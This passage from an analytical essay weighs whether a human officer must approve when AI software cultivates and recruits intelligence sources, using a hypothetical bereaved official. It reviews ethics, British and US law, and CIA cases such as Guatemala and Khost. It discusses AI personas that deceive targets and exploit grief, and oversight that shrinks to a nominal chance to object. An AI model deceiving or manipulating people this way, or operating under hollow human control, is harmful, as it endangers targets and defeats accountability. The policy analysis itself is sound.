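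A better reason is that the lie concerns the risk Osman is asked to accept. If he thinks a friend would argue for his rescue, and no such friend exists, he has misjudged his danger. The service could correct this by telling him before the formal pitch that much of the friendship was automated. SCSP does not include this disclosure among its safeguards, though it warns that an asset who finds out for himself may feel betrayed and stop cooperating.

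### Feigned love, blackmail and the use of grief

Some ways of recruiting people may be wrong even when the aim is good. A system that learns from its successes is likely to find these methods, because they sometimes work. Defenders of human control conclude that someone with a conscience must decide whether the system's best tactic is used on a target. SCSP's description of what AI might do gives the argument some force. SCSP describes a system trained to optimise for successful recruitments within certain constraints. If one approach failed, the system would try a different one on the next candidate, running automated tests of recruitment tactics at scale. It would then apply what it learned from Osman's reaction to condolences to the next widower.

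Parry reports that Fabre allows some kinds of manipulation and forbids others. Fabre considers an official who is having an affair with another man in a country where that is a crime. A service may sometimes threaten to expose him if this makes him do what he morally ought to do anyway, though carrying out the threat may be wrong. But the service may never send its own officer to seduce him under a false identity, because his consent to sex would be invalid and the seduction would therefore be rape.

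Parry doubts that the ban can be absolute. He considers Zheng Pingru, a Chinese socialite who spied on the Japanese occupiers. She formed a sexual relationship with Ding Mocun, a senior officer of the brutal collaborationist secret police, to get information and help others assassinate him. Parry finds it very counter-intuitive to say that she acted wrongly. He also imagines an intelligence service that sends vouchers to the official for a gay bar where it has installed hidden cameras. The official sleeps with a man who knows nothing of the plan. Because that man has not deceived him, Fabre's reason for the ban does not apply.

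There is a similar gap in the arguments against feigned love by an AI persona. The argument from invalid consent does not apply, because there is no sexual contact. If it is wrong, the reason must be that the service makes someone attached to a person who does not exist and then uses the attachment to get him to risk his life. That seems reason enough to forbid it in nearly every case, though a defender of Zheng Pingru might allow it against someone like Ding.

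Human officers have done all of this without software. In *Tinker, Tailor, Soldier, Informer*, Dudai (2023) describes recruitment in insurgencies and occupied territories, where security forces have pressed people into informing by threatening to reveal that they are gay. He also sees a flaw in Fabre's distinction between making a threat and carrying it out. If a service often makes the threat but never carries it out, people will soon stop believing it, so a policy of empty threats creates pressure to expose someone.

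This history undermines any claim that a human decision is humane merely because a human makes it. It also supports an argument against strictly requiring human decisions, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin made about soldiers. He argued that a robot might follow the laws of war more reliably than people do because it need not act from fear or anger. In espionage, the argument is that software should apply written limits because it could do so every time, while officers break them under pressure. An officer hoping for promotion might persuade herself that Osman would welcome company this week. A program with a rule against pitching anyone bereaved in the past three months would not approach him, provided it followed the rule.

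The argument holds only for limits that someone has thought to write down. A rule protecting people who have lost a spouse does not protect a man whose closest friend has died. Consistency also spreads errors, because a badly drafted rule harms everyone the system applies it to, while one officer's misjudgement harms only the people she deals with. Still, the argument is a good reason to build firm prohibitions into the software, and good officers would have no reason to object.

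### The duty of care, and how many people a service can protect

A service that recruits Osman takes on duties to him that may last for decades. SCSP lists training him, not pushing him into extreme danger, getting him and his family out if he is about to be exposed, and keeping promises of money or asylum. The service also cannot disregard him because he is a foreigner. In *Spying Through a Glass Darkly*, a review of Fabre's book for the CIA's journal, Gartin (2023) quotes Fabre's view that we owe protection to all human beings wherever they live.

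One can argue from this duty that whoever decides to recruit Osman makes him a promise, and that a machine should not make promises because it cannot be bound by them. The best reply is that institutions already keep such promises. Case officers move on or retire, and the agency pays the pension and sends the car to the border. The promise can therefore count even if no particular officer befriends Osman. But the agency can only bind itself through people with the authority to commit its money and its rescuers, and one of those people ought to know that Osman exists before the agency makes the commitment to him.

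The duty also limits how many sources a service should recruit. Dudai points out that Britain smuggled one prized source, Oleg Gordievsky, out of the Soviet Union, while thousands of Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza are at risk as suspected collaborators without adequate protection from Israel. If software makes it easy to recruit fifty people like Osman, the service needs fifty workable escape plans. An officer who reviews only Osman's file might approve it in good conscience without asking whether the rescue team is already committed elsewhere.

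Proportionality raises a similar difficulty. An individual act is proportionate if the likely intelligence justifies the harm, and SCSP's example of a disproportionate act is using a deepfake avatar to recruit a low-level source. Dudai argues that individually acceptable recruitments can add up to an illegitimate harm. When a service recruits on a large scale, communities grow suspicious of their own members, armed groups kill more real and supposed informers, and people act on private grudges by accusing their enemies of spying. Fabre concedes that mass recruitment cannot be justified where it does this much damage, but adds that giving it up could also lead to deaths in the short term.

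Dudai's evidence comes mostly from conflicts in which a state controls the population it recruits from, so it may not apply to recruitment in a foreign defence ministry. Even there, a security service that learned of fifty automated approaches would probably investigate many more than fifty people. Fabre also discusses the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus's warning that agencies are tempted to use cheap spying technology where the cost and vulnerability of human sources would have made them hesitate. AI reduces the cost of using human sources, but they remain just as vulnerable.

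Personas that "cast a wide net" also deceive innocent people on purpose. Fabre finds this harder to justify than deceiving them as a side effect of deceiving someone dangerous, as when a spy who lives in a commander's household may have to deceive the family as well. A system that befriends a thousand strangers to find three useful ones intentionally deceives all thousand, most of whom threaten nobody. An officer who approves only the final three has not considered the other 997, so someone also has to decide how many people the system may deceive.

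### What delay can cost

Fabre's account also supports an argument against strict approval rules. She thinks spying can be a duty, because governments that miss a threat fail the people they should protect. If waiting for permission sometimes means missing the only chance to learn of an attack, a rule that always requires permission will sometimes lead to deaths. She also says an officer who must act on uncertain evidence is right to go ahead if, in her best professional judgement, holding back is riskier.

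Suppose the first missiles leave the factory in six days and Osman knows where they are going. Waiting two months out of respect for his grief might then be indefensible, but waiting two hours for an officer to read the file would hardly matter, since the software has been watching him for months. For such emergencies, the agency needs a duty officer who is awake at night and has the authority to say yes.

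When an asset is already in danger, however, software should send the escape instructions that the asset and the service agreed in advance, without waiting for anyone. If Osman writes that the police are on the stairs, he would bear the harm of any delay, and the message is meant to reduce his danger.

A strict rule can also reduce Osman's privacy. In Fabre's view, as Parry explains it, only a human observer can violate someone's privacy, so automated trawling of data mostly does not. A rule that makes an officer read everything before she decides would therefore expose Osman more than the software alone did, including the messages he sent his sister-in-law after the funeral. The intrusion is probably worth it if the service is seriously thinking of recruiting him, because those messages may show that he is in no state to decide. It would not be worth it for all thousand people in the trawl.

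### Whether a rival's practice justifies copying it

SCSP warns that adversary services have no constraints on how they exploit data and that American agencies could be outmatched if they do not act. A further argument from rivalry is that rivals will let AI recruit people without waiting for human approval, that a service that does wait will lose sources and leave its own citizens less safe, and that it may therefore drop the approval too.

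Fabre comes closest to supporting this when she discusses spying technologies whose long-term effects nobody can foresee. Caution is a reason to leave them alone. But if enemies will go ahead regardless, she says, it seems impermissibly imprudent for political leaders to hold back on principle. She suggests international agreements, like the conventions against certain weapons, as an imperfect solution. Such agreements would be harder to reach for espionage, because states prefer not to admit to it and inspectors can hardly verify it.

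Her point supports learning how such systems work, building defences against them and perhaps using some of them, but it does not show that a service may do to Osman whatever a rival would. A rival's conduct, such as exploiting widowers, can affect necessity and proportionality by changing how urgently the service needs his information, but it does not change his responsibility for the missiles or whether he is fit to consent.

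Gartin quotes a useful test from Fabre: "We cannot claim a fundamental right that we deny to others." Few American officials would accept that a Chinese system could exploit the grief of a Pentagon accountant because the CIA might otherwise get ahead. If that excuse is valid for Washington, it is also valid for Beijing, and each side can then cite the other's use of it as evidence that it would otherwise fall behind.

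Fabre imagines a state that receives intelligence another state's service obtained through sexual blackmail. The receiving state's own officers refuse on moral grounds to blackmail anyone that way, but Fabre is inclined to let the state use the intelligence as grounds for surveillance if it can corroborate it. One may disagree with her about the tainted information, but the example shows that a service can deal with the world as it is without adopting every method that others use.

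How much a service loses to its rivals by keeping a human decision also depends on when in the recruitment that decision comes. A senior officer's approval adds perhaps a day to a recruitment that has taken eight months. Reading conversations closely enough to control them is a much greater disadvantage, because it limits how many the service can run. Services are therefore under more pressure to reduce supervision during cultivation than to drop the final approval. A service could reduce that supervision and still report that a human decides.

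### The week of the funeral

A defender of approaching Osman immediately could say that his anger is reasonable, since the ministry refused to help his wife and her death may have shown him what kind of state he works for. Leaving him alone for his own good treats a grown man like a child, which is also a failure of respect. A human officer who heard the news might have gone to the funeral with the same purpose, so it would be odd to object only because software suggested it.

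One argument for waiting is that the forecast estimates only whether Osman will say yes this week. Even a high score doesn't show whether he will stand by that answer in spring, whether he understands that he could go to prison, or who would look after his children if he did. All of these affect whether it is right to recruit him.

It would help to know whether he had doubts about the missile programme before his wife fell ill. If he did, he will still have them in two months, when he can weigh the danger better, and the service loses little by waiting. If he didn't, the service would be relying on his grief to recruit him. But the missiles leave in six days, so approaching him now might still be the lesser evil, provided that the danger to him is proportionate and nobody has a less harmful way to find out where they are going. Whoever decides should know that they are using a man's bereavement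 and be prepared to defend the decision later.

The consistency and responsibility arguments are more compatible here than they first appear. Software could refuse on its own to try to recruit recently bereaved people, but only a named person could lift the refusal, so a program could not put Osman at risk of execution by making an exception. A mistaken refusal may lose the service a source, which can be serious in an emergency, so an officer needs to be able to overrule it quickly.

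### If the machine were better

Several arguments for a human decision-maker rest on the flaws of present AI systems. The objection to black boxes would lapse if software could accurately explain why it chose Osman. The worry that software cannot tell acceptance from despair would also lapse if it became reliably better at this than officers are. Fabre's main objection to mass surveillance is similar. According to Parry, she objects that biased systems put most of the burden on groups that are already disadvantaged, and she accepts that this objection would disappear if the bias did.

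Matthias's responsibility gap may remain even as AI systems improve. A more capable system might be more dependable on average but harder to predict, because it can generate more options. Whether the gap narrows would depend on how well people could foresee and limit the system's behaviour, and greater skill at recruiting agents does not guarantee that they could.

Other arguments would still hold if the software improved. The service would still need a just aim and a person to commit it to protecting Osman. The harms of recruiting too many people would probably grow, since a better system could recruit more people. Officers might also lose the judgement that approval depends on. If AI does all the cultivating, senior officers in 2045 may never have met someone like Osman in person. Fabre says that officers' superiors owe them the means to develop this judgement.

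These lasting arguments partly support a stricter view, that AI should not cultivate sources at all. An AI that cultivates Osman under a false human identity offers him a friendship it cannot give, and he takes risks partly because he relies on that friendship. The service is therefore deceiving him about something that bears on his survival, and a signature after six months cannot undo that. A more skilled AI makes the deception worse because he is less likely to notice it. On this view, AI may search records and advise the case officer, as in Mulligan's version, but a person must talk to the source.

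The obvious reply is that a case officer's friendship is often a performance too, and that some sources want money or revenge and would not care whether a human was typing. The argument also doesn't apply to software that identifies itself, such as a system that tells a walk-in it is automated and takes down his story. It is strongest against the use that SCSP finds most promising, in which an AI persona that the target believes is human makes friendly small talk for months. A service that accepted the argument would have to send an officer to lunch with Osman, and it could cultivate only as many people as its officers could meet.

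## What law and agency rules already require

No published law in Britain or the United States requires a service to send a human officer to meet Osman. Lawmakers have mostly specified who must approve the use of a source, a crime by a source, or certain secret acts abroad. They wrote most of these rules before software could hold a conversation, so they assigned the decisions to people without considering that anything else might make them.

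Officers are bound by internal agency rules as well as public law. These rules, such as those the CIA adopted in 1995 on recruiting sources with violent records, are largely secret. They may require signed approval for acts that no statute addresses.

### Three people for every British source

Suppose Osman's ministry posts him to its embassy in London, and MI5, Britain's domestic security service, wants to recruit him there. Part II of the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* lets an official authorise the use of a "covert human intelligence source" only if she believes that it is necessary on a listed ground, such as national security, that it is proportionate, and that arrangements exist for managing the source. Someone "holding an office, rank or position" with the service must at all times have day-to-day responsibility for dealing with Osman and for his security and welfare.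 Another such person must oversee how the service uses him, and someone must be responsible for the records.

The Home Office's *Covert Human Intelligence Sources revised code of practice* (2022), which public authorities must take into account, calls the person who deals with Osman the handler and the supervisor the controller. The handler's job is close to that of a case officer. The authorising officer must be a third person and must grant permission personally. The Home Office's *Covert human intelligence sources use and conduct authorisation process factsheet* describes this separation as a safeguard against one officer granting an inappropriate authorisation.

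Software holds no office or rank, so it could not be Osman's handler. It could still write every message he receives, as long as an officer was responsible for dealing with him, because the Act specifies who is accountable for his welfare but doesn't specify who or what talks to him.

The written application to the authorising officer must explain why the operation is necessary and proportionate, what the source will do, and who else it may affect. It must be fair and balanced, and the applicant must make reasonable efforts to include anything that weakens the case. The officer must also have an assessment of what would probably happen to Osman if his role became known. If a language model drafted the application and the assessment, the duty to include contrary evidence would still apply, but the code has no test of whether she understood how the model chose that evidence.

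The code comes closest to addressing that problem in its guidance on online work, which says the risk assessment should consider any gap in technical skill between the source and the handler or authorising officer, and how it might weaken oversight. The Home Office wrote this with people in mind, but the concern applies even more to an officer supervising a model she cannot understand.

### Months of contact before recruitment

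SCSP would have its software stop before formal recruitment. British rules can require approval much earlier, because they depend on when a covert relationship begins. Under Part II, a person becomes a source by forming or maintaining a relationship with someone in order to obtain information covertly. The definition covers an undercover officer as well as the asset she hopes to recruit.

The Home Office gives the example of a shopkeeper who sells alcohol to children. A child sent in to make one purchase probably forms no relationship with him. If he sells only to people he trusts, and an operative befriends him over several visits, the authority should obtain an authorisation. Online, an investigator does not need an authorisation to follow people and like their posts using a false persona, but probably needs one to engage someone to learn information or arrange a meeting.

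An officer who sends Osman friendly messages under a false name for six months should therefore have approval from near the start. An authorisation would also need to cover asking him to spy, because the "use" of a source includes inducing someone to become one.

The definition is harder to apply to an AI persona because it refers to "a person" who forms a relationship. The more sensible reading is that the officer running the persona has the relationship, as she would if she wrote Osman letters. The authorisation would then name her and describe what she may do through the software. A more literal reading is that no person has a relationship with Osman until he agrees to help, so Part II does not apply to the months of chat before then. That reading would let a service avoid Part II during those months by having software write the messages. The service would still have to consider Article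 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The Home Office accepts that covertly manipulating a relationship may engage Article 8 even if the authority learns nothing private.

The code also covers personas that "cast a wide net". In its example of an online operation against people who share indecent images of children, undercover officers first engage with suspected groups under one general authorisation. When they identify particular suspects for closer contact, a senior officer decides whether to authorise that contact within the existing operation or as a new one. A service could use the same two stages for AI personas, with one approval for engaging on the forums and another for closer contact with each person who seemed promising.

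An authorisation may cover people whose names are not yet known. The code gives the example of "Mr X and his close associates", with new names added at a later review. An officer could therefore approve contact with "procurement staff at the ministry" and learn afterwards that the software had written to forty of them. But if the service deliberately deceives people it does not suspect of anything, the code classes the effect on them as intended intrusion, which the officer must justify. This requirement would be a real obstacle to any plan to befriend a thousand strangers in order to find three sources.

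Osman's bereavement could also matter, because the code allows vulnerable adults to act as sources only in exceptional circumstances. The term covers people who may be unable to protect themselves from exploitation because of mental disorder or vulnerability, age, illness or disability. Ordinary grief might not meet that definition, but severe depression could. The service would then have to inform the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the independent official who oversees these powers, within seven working days. Software that ranked people by emotional distress would tend to put forward the people for whom the code requires the most caution.

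Once the authorising officer has agreed, she does not approve each task. The Home Office advises against authorisations so narrow that every task needs a new one. British practice here resembles approving a bounded plan. If the handler wants to use Osman in a significantly greater or different way, the proposal must go back to the authorising officer before anyone puts it to Osman. An AI that had been asking him what he remembered of a contract would probably have to go back to her before asking him to photograph the ledger.

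These rules are weaker than a flat ban on unapproved contact. The code states that a service does not act unlawfully merely because it fails to obtain an available authorisation, and describes authorisation as "advisable". But a service without one risks a court finding that it breached Osman's rights, or having to report the failure as an error, so it has a strong reason to get the signature.

### Crimes by a source

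Taking the ledger out of the embassy might be theft, and an ordinary authorisation does not cover crimes. The *Covert Human Intelligence Sources (Criminal Conduct) Act 2021* added a separate power to authorise them. The official must believe that the crime is proportionate and that it is necessary for national security, for preventing or detecting crime or disorder, or for the country's economic well-being. Section 29B of the 2000 Act also requires her to consider whether a lawful act could reasonably achieve the same end.

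This rule would be particularly hard to comply with if an AI improvised. The authorisation must describe the conduct, and the service must ensure that Osman understands its limits. If the officer permits him to copy one ledger and the software then asks him to take a colleague's access card, the authorisation does not make the second act lawful. Osman could face prosecution for doing what he thought the service wanted. The service would also have to report that it had tasked him without authority.

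Osman can commit the crime as soon as the authorising officer agrees, without a judge's prior approval. The service must notify a Judicial Commissioner within seven days. If the commissioner objects, the authorising officer consults someone more senior and decides what to do. The law therefore leaves the decision with an official inside the service, and the commissioner's objection may come after Osman has already taken the ledger.

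### A minister's signature for acts abroad

Osman is harder to protect once he goes home. The Secret Intelligence Service, or MI6, would run him there. When a deployment abroad is authorised under the *Intelligence Services Act 1994*, the service usually doesn't have to consider a separate authorisation under Part II. Statute may then not require the safeguards about handlers, vulnerable adults and befriended shopkeepers.

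Section 7 of the 1994 Act lets a Secretary of State, normally the foreign secretary for MI6, authorise acts abroad that would otherwise make someone liable under British criminal or civil law. The minister must be satisfied that the acts are necessary for the service's functions and that arrangements exist to keep their nature and likely consequences reasonable. The authorisation lasts six months, and the minister can renew it.

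Approval is at a high level, but the minister may authorise one act, a type of act, or whatever a specified operation involves, so one authorisation could cover many conversations with people whose names the minister never sees. IPCO, the office that supports the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, described section 7 in its annual report for 2017 as covering "a specific act or a range of activities".

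Section 7 also lifts liability rather than licensing espionage in general, so it does not require the minister to approve befriending Osman if no step in doing so would break British law. The Act places MI6's operations under the control of its Chief but leaves who approves an ordinary recruitment to the service's internal rules.

The minister can attach conditions to an authorisation. A foreign secretary could therefore require an officer to approve each AI persona's first private message in operations under section 7, without a new law. If any minister has done so, the authorisation would be secret.

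### What American law reserves

American law reserves a decision for the president in only one part of this field, covert action, which means an attempt to influence conditions abroad while hiding the American role. Before the government carries out a covert action, section 503 of the National Security Act requires the president to issue a "finding" that it supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding must be in writing, except in an emergency, when an official must write it up within 48 hours. It cannot approve something that has already happened.

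The definition of covert action excludes activities whose main purpose is to acquire intelligence. The CIA could therefore recruit Osman and have him photograph the ledger without a finding, but it would need one to have him alter invoices so that the missile factory received faulty parts. An AI handler that suggested altering the invoices on its own initiative could turn intelligence collection into an unauthorised covert action, and the president could not authorise it retroactively by signing a finding. The disinformation that MARA recommended to hide its interest in ALMOND might not need a finding, because the statute also excludes traditional measures to protect the security of government programmes.

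For ordinary collection, the main public document is Executive Order 12333, which Ronald Reagan signed in 1981 and later presidents amended. It lets agencies collect information about Americans only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. It also bans assassination and restricts secret participation in organisations in the United States. An agency would have to follow the approved procedures if its persona joined an American professional association to look for sources, but the restriction would not apply to a similar association in Osman's country. The order does not specify who must approve the recruitment of a foreign official, so the senior approval that SCSP describes must come from the agencies' own rules.

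The FBI's rules are closer to the British ones. The attorney general's guidelines on confidential human sources, as issued in 2006, forbid the FBI to authorise a source to take part in violence, except in self-defence. For the most serious crimes that the FBI may authorise, the head of the field office and a federal prosecutor must both give written approval beforehand, which lasts no more than 90 days. An agent then reviews the limits with the source in front of a witness. The prosecutor is outside the FBI and has to approve the authorisation, whereas the British commissioner only comments on it. The Justice Department has since revised the guidelines, so these details may have changed.

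| Decision | Who decides | In an emergency | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a source in Britain | An authorising officer of set rank | Oral approval, or approval by a designated urgent-case officer, for 72 hours | Investigatory Powers Commissioner |
| A crime by a source in Britain | An authorising officer, separately | The same | A Judicial Commissioner, notified within seven days |
| Acts abroad that would break British law | A Secretary of State | A senior official may sign if the minister has expressly agreed; it lapses after five working days | Investigatory Powers Commissioner |
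| American covert action | The president | Oral approval, written up within 48 hours | The intelligence committees of Congress |
| A serious crime by an FBI source | The head of the field office and a federal prosecutor | Oral approval in exceptional cases | The prosecutor, before the act |

None of these rules mentions AI. They assume that a person with a rank makes the decision, so a service that let software grant one of these approvals would be breaking them. But they leave a lot of work to be done before and after the approval, and an AI could do most of it.

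### An "opportunity" to influence the decision

Section 96 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* bars British intelligence services from making a decision that significantly affects someone based entirely on automated processing of their personal data. Letting software choose Osman and approach him with no human involved looks like a clear breach, since he could go to prison as a result.

Parliament defined the ban more narrowly in Part 5 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which changed the rules for automated decisions in three settings. For businesses and most public bodies, and for the police, a decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an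 opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". That definition has applied since 5 February 2026.

The difference would decide a case like MARA's. Suppose the system tells an officer that it will write to ALMOND at noon unless she objects, and she is busy with thirty-nine other conversations. A bank that closed someone's account like this would have trouble showing that a person was meaningfully involved, but an intelligence service could say the officer had an opportunity to reject the message. The section does not require her to have read the file, understood the score or been at her desk.

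When the police invoke national security, they are bound by a stricter rule than section 96. They may withhold some of the usual safeguards, such as telling a person about an automated decision, but they must reconsider the decision as soon as they reasonably can, with meaningful human involvement, which section 96 does not require.

The ban also does not apply to a decision that the law requires or authorises, and a service might argue that a section 7 authorisation is enough. Section 97 gives people a right to have some automated decisions reconsidered, but they cannot use it if they don't know about the decision. Both the ban and the section 97 right are subject to a general exemption where national security requires it, and a minister's certificate is conclusive evidence that it does, subject to appeal. A service would have an obvious reason to claim this exemption rather than tell Osman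 that software had selected him.

The weaker test requires less involvement from an intelligence officer in a decision that could get a man killed than from a bank clerk in closing his account. Some defenders of the test would say that spies need speed and secrecy, and that ministers and commissioners already watch them closely. Those reasons may explain why Parliament let the services avoid notifying anyone, but they do not justify requiring less human involvement in the decision.

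### Washington's rules on AI

American officials have written more about AI itself, but less of it has lasted. In 2020 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published AI ethics principles for the intelligence agencies. These called for human judgment to temper the technology's recommendations, especially where an action might deprive people of constitutional rights or civil liberties. An agency could follow them without reserving any particular decision for an officer, and their emphasis on constitutional rights gave little protection to foreigners abroad.

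President Biden's National Security Memorandum-25 of October 2024 came with a more specific framework. It banned some uses of AI and required testing, trained operators and human oversight for other, high-risk uses. One ban covered inferring a person's emotional state from data about them, except for a "lawful and justified reason". MARA's reading of ALMOND as frustrated and withdrawn might well have fallen under this ban. An agency would have answered that recruiting a valuable source was such a reason, but it would at least have had to make that argument to its own lawyers.

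That framework no longer applies. In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to review his predecessor's AI policies. On 5 June 2026 he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds Biden's memorandum, as Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* notes. The new memorandum also rescinds "associated guidance", which must include the framework. It does not name the 2020 principles, but agencies have to bring all relevant policies into line with it and review them every year.

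Commentators disagree about the direction of the change. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new document only pays lip service to civil liberties. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw the document and an executive order on AI security from the same week as a sign of greater caution after the administration's hands-off start.

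Both sides can find support in the memorandum. The White House tells agencies to give their staff the most advanced models "without delay", but also demands that AI systems be reliable, steerable and controllable. On source operations, EPIC has the better case for now, because the memorandum withdraws a list of specific bans without a comparable public replacement.

The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". An officer who could monitor MARA and halt it after it had written to ALMOND would meet this definition, even if nobody had approved the message. The memorandum does not list decisions that a person must make, and it does not mention recruiting sources.

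Agency heads remain accountable, but the duties that come with that accountability concern free speech, unlawful surveillance, ideological bias, and Americans' rights and privacy. None of them protects Osman from an unfair approach. Even if one did, he could not rely on it, because the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

Another clause requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This makes sense for a service whose software must not fail during an escape. But it also removes a possible outside check, because a developer who learned that its model was exploiting bereaved people could not simply switch it off. The agencies using the system would hold the power to stop it.

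The White House ordered a more detailed, government-wide policy on AI in national security systems by 3 September 2026. It should follow the rules for civilian agencies "as far as appropriate". Those rules, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in 2025, require human oversight of high-impact uses, but that qualifier leaves room to drop the requirement for secret operations. The memorandum also called for a classified annex on sensitive matters, which is the most likely place for any rule on AI and human sources. Such a rule might require an officer's approval before the first message to a potential source or only before the recruitment, and outsiders could not tell which.

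## Past operations in which officers approved the risks

Officers approved recruitments and dangerous meetings long before anyone proposed involving AI, but the public part of that history overrepresents failures. An approval usually becomes public because someone died, went to prison or complained to an inspector, while a refusal that kept a source alive leaves nothing to investigate. The CIA's known failures can therefore show how human approval goes wrong, but not how often it fails or succeeds.

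### Guatemala and the rules of 1995

In March 1995, allegations surfaced linking the CIA to human rights abuses in Guatemala. President Clinton ordered a government-wide review by the Intelligence Oversight Board, a White House panel. The Clinton Library holds about 9,000 pages of the board's records on the case, which cover the murder of Michael Devine, an American, and the disappearance of Efraín Bámaca, a guerrilla leader married to an American lawyer. Much of the anger concerned a Guatemalan army officer on the CIA's payroll. In July, the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the board seemed to disagree with CIA investigators who had played down the evidence of the officer's direct part in the two killings.

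A year later the Intelligence Oversight Board essentially cleared CIA officers of involvement in the killings, according to the Los Angeles Times (1996), but it criticised their choice of sources. Its *Report on the Guatemala Review* (1996) describes credible allegations that several assets ordered, planned or took part in assassinations, torture or kidnappings while working for the agency. The CIA knew of many of these allegations at the time. Some were weak, because they came from other assets who faced similar accusations or had grudges.

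Chiefs of station and managers at headquarters decided whether to recruit and keep these assets. In one important case, the station asked headquarters for authority to recruit a man but failed to remind it that he had earlier faced an allegation of assassination. More often, the station reported what it heard and headquarters did nothing. A reliable report linked one asset directly to an assassination, yet none of the officials the board interviewed remembered him as a human rights problem. The board found no written evidence that anyone had deliberated about him before late 1994.

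The board called this conduct "probably the predictable result" of an arrangement in which the only people weighing an asset's value against his record earned promotions and awards by recruiting and keeping productive assets. They also weighed the two informally. The CIA had set up an asset validation system in 1989 to drop sources who were security risks or not worth their pay, so it would have missed the killers even if stations had used it diligently, which they did not. By late 1994, only two-thirds of the assets in Guatemala had been validated. In a survey that year, 9 per cent of staff in the operations directorate thought that promotion panels rewarded good validation work.

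New guidance moved the decision to senior officials. It generally barred relationships with people credibly accused of serious abuses, but these officials could authorise exceptions when national interests justified them. The board dates the guidance to February 1996, but most people call it the 1995 guidelines, perhaps because the agency's director had already ordered corrective measures in 1995 (Deutch, 1996, *DCI John Deutch Statement on IOB*).

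*Good Intelligence is the Best Weapon Against International Terrorism* (2000), a chapter of the report by the National Commission on Terrorism, which Congress had established, criticized the guidelines. The commission argued that only people close to terrorists can reveal their plans, and that such people have often been involved in killings. It said the approval procedures had deterred and delayed their recruitment and had forced the United States to rely too heavily on foreign intelligence services. It also said that morale had collapsed and that a significant number of case officers had resigned or retired early. The commission wanted the CIA to stop applying the guidelines to terrorist informants and return to the older process, in which managers judged the risks of each recruitment.

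In June 2000, Paul Bremer, chairman of the National Commission on Terrorism, told senators that an officer who wanted to recruit a terrorist had to go through a series of committees at headquarters, which started by presuming that the recruitment was a bad idea. By the time they had finished, he said, the man might have disappeared or the attack might have happened. The hearing was published as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report of the National Commission on Terrorism* (2000).

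The CIA replied that headquarters had never turned down a request to recruit a valuable terrorist source. Richard Shelby, the committee's chairman, relayed this reply but doubted that it answered the criticism, since the rules might have made officers reluctant to take the risk at all. His vice-chairman, Richard Bryan, defended the rules. He accepted that the CIA must sometimes work with violent people but wanted someone senior to oversee those cases, and as far as he knew the policy had worked well.

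Both the commission and the CIA could have been right. If officers stopped proposing difficult recruitments, headquarters would have had none to refuse. Counting refusals can help an inspector spot automatic approvals, but it would not have measured the harm Shelby had in mind. It would have helped to know how many such recruitments officers proposed before and after the change, and how long each approval took. The commission published neither figure and gave no example of a source the CIA had lost, though secrecy may have prevented it from doing so. The benefit of the change is just as hard to measure, because reports do not record the abusers whom the CIA decided not to hire.

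In October 2001, after the attacks of 11 September, the CIA loosened parts of the guidelines so that officers could recruit people inside terrorist groups. In December, Congress directed the agency to rescind the guidelines. The argument over them was still unsettled in July 2002, when a congressional subcommittee listed the reluctance to recruit unsavoury people among the failures that preceded the attacks, and CIA officials disputed it.

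### The doctor at Khost

The CIA continued to rely on foreign services after the rules ended. In January 2009 Ali bin Zeid, an officer in Jordan's intelligence service, brought in Humam al-Balawi, a doctor who had been writing violent anti-Western blogs. Balawi seemed to break after three days of questioning. He later offered to travel to Pakistan's tribal areas and look for al-Qaeda's leaders.

Balawi sent back impressive material. In *The Triple Agent*, a review for the CIA's journal of a book by the journalist Joby Warrick, Garber mentions a video of Balawi with a close aide of Osama bin Laden. In November Balawi wrote that he was treating Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's second in command, whom no Westerner had seen since 2002. His description of Zawahiri's medical condition matched what the CIA knew. The agency's director, Leon Panetta, briefed President Obama.

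Headquarters and officers in the field agreed to meet Balawi at a CIA base near Khost, in Afghanistan. He arrived on 30 December. No CIA officer had met him before, but the agency considered him reliable, so guards did not search him at the perimeter. A large group came out to greet him. He got out of the car on the side away from the men who were waiting to pat him down. They drew their guns, and he detonated a suicide vest. The explosion killed five CIA officers, two contractors, bin Zeid and an Afghan driver, according to VOA. It also wounded six more CIA officers.

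Panetta told his staff about the agency's internal review in October 2010, in a message reproduced in Washingtonian's *CIA Releases Report on Deadly Afghanistan Bombing* (2010). He wrote that Balawi had provided information that the CIA had verified independently. But accurate information shows only that a source has access, not whom he is working for, and a hostile service may well give away some true information to get its agent accepted. Someone needed to test Balawi's loyalty as well, and Garber notes that nobody carried out a formal counterintelligence vetting.

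Three weeks before the attack, a Jordanian intelligence officer also warned a CIA officer in Jordan that Balawi might be working for al-Qaeda and might be planning to lure Americans into a trap. According to a New York Times account of the review, carried by NDTV, the CIA officer did not tell his superiors. He seems to have thought the Jordanian was jealous of bin Zeid, the colleague running Balawi, and wanted to spoil the operation.

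That suspicion was reasonable, because rivals in an intelligence service do undermine each other. But the officer in Jordan could not settle it alone, and by keeping the warning to himself he made the decision for everyone above him. Those who approved the meeting had the video and the medical details but, as far as the public account shows, not the warning, the one report that might have made them insist on a search.

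Darren LaBonte, who worked with bin Zeid in Amman, also had doubts. Warrick reports that LaBonte thought too many people were involved, the operation was moving too quickly, and Balawi was dictating the terms. These were an experienced officer's reasons for slowing down, and they did not depend on secret evidence about Balawi. But there was pressure to proceed. The CIA had been looking for Zawahiri for years, the president was expecting results, and higher officials had told the base to receive Balawi as a welcome guest.

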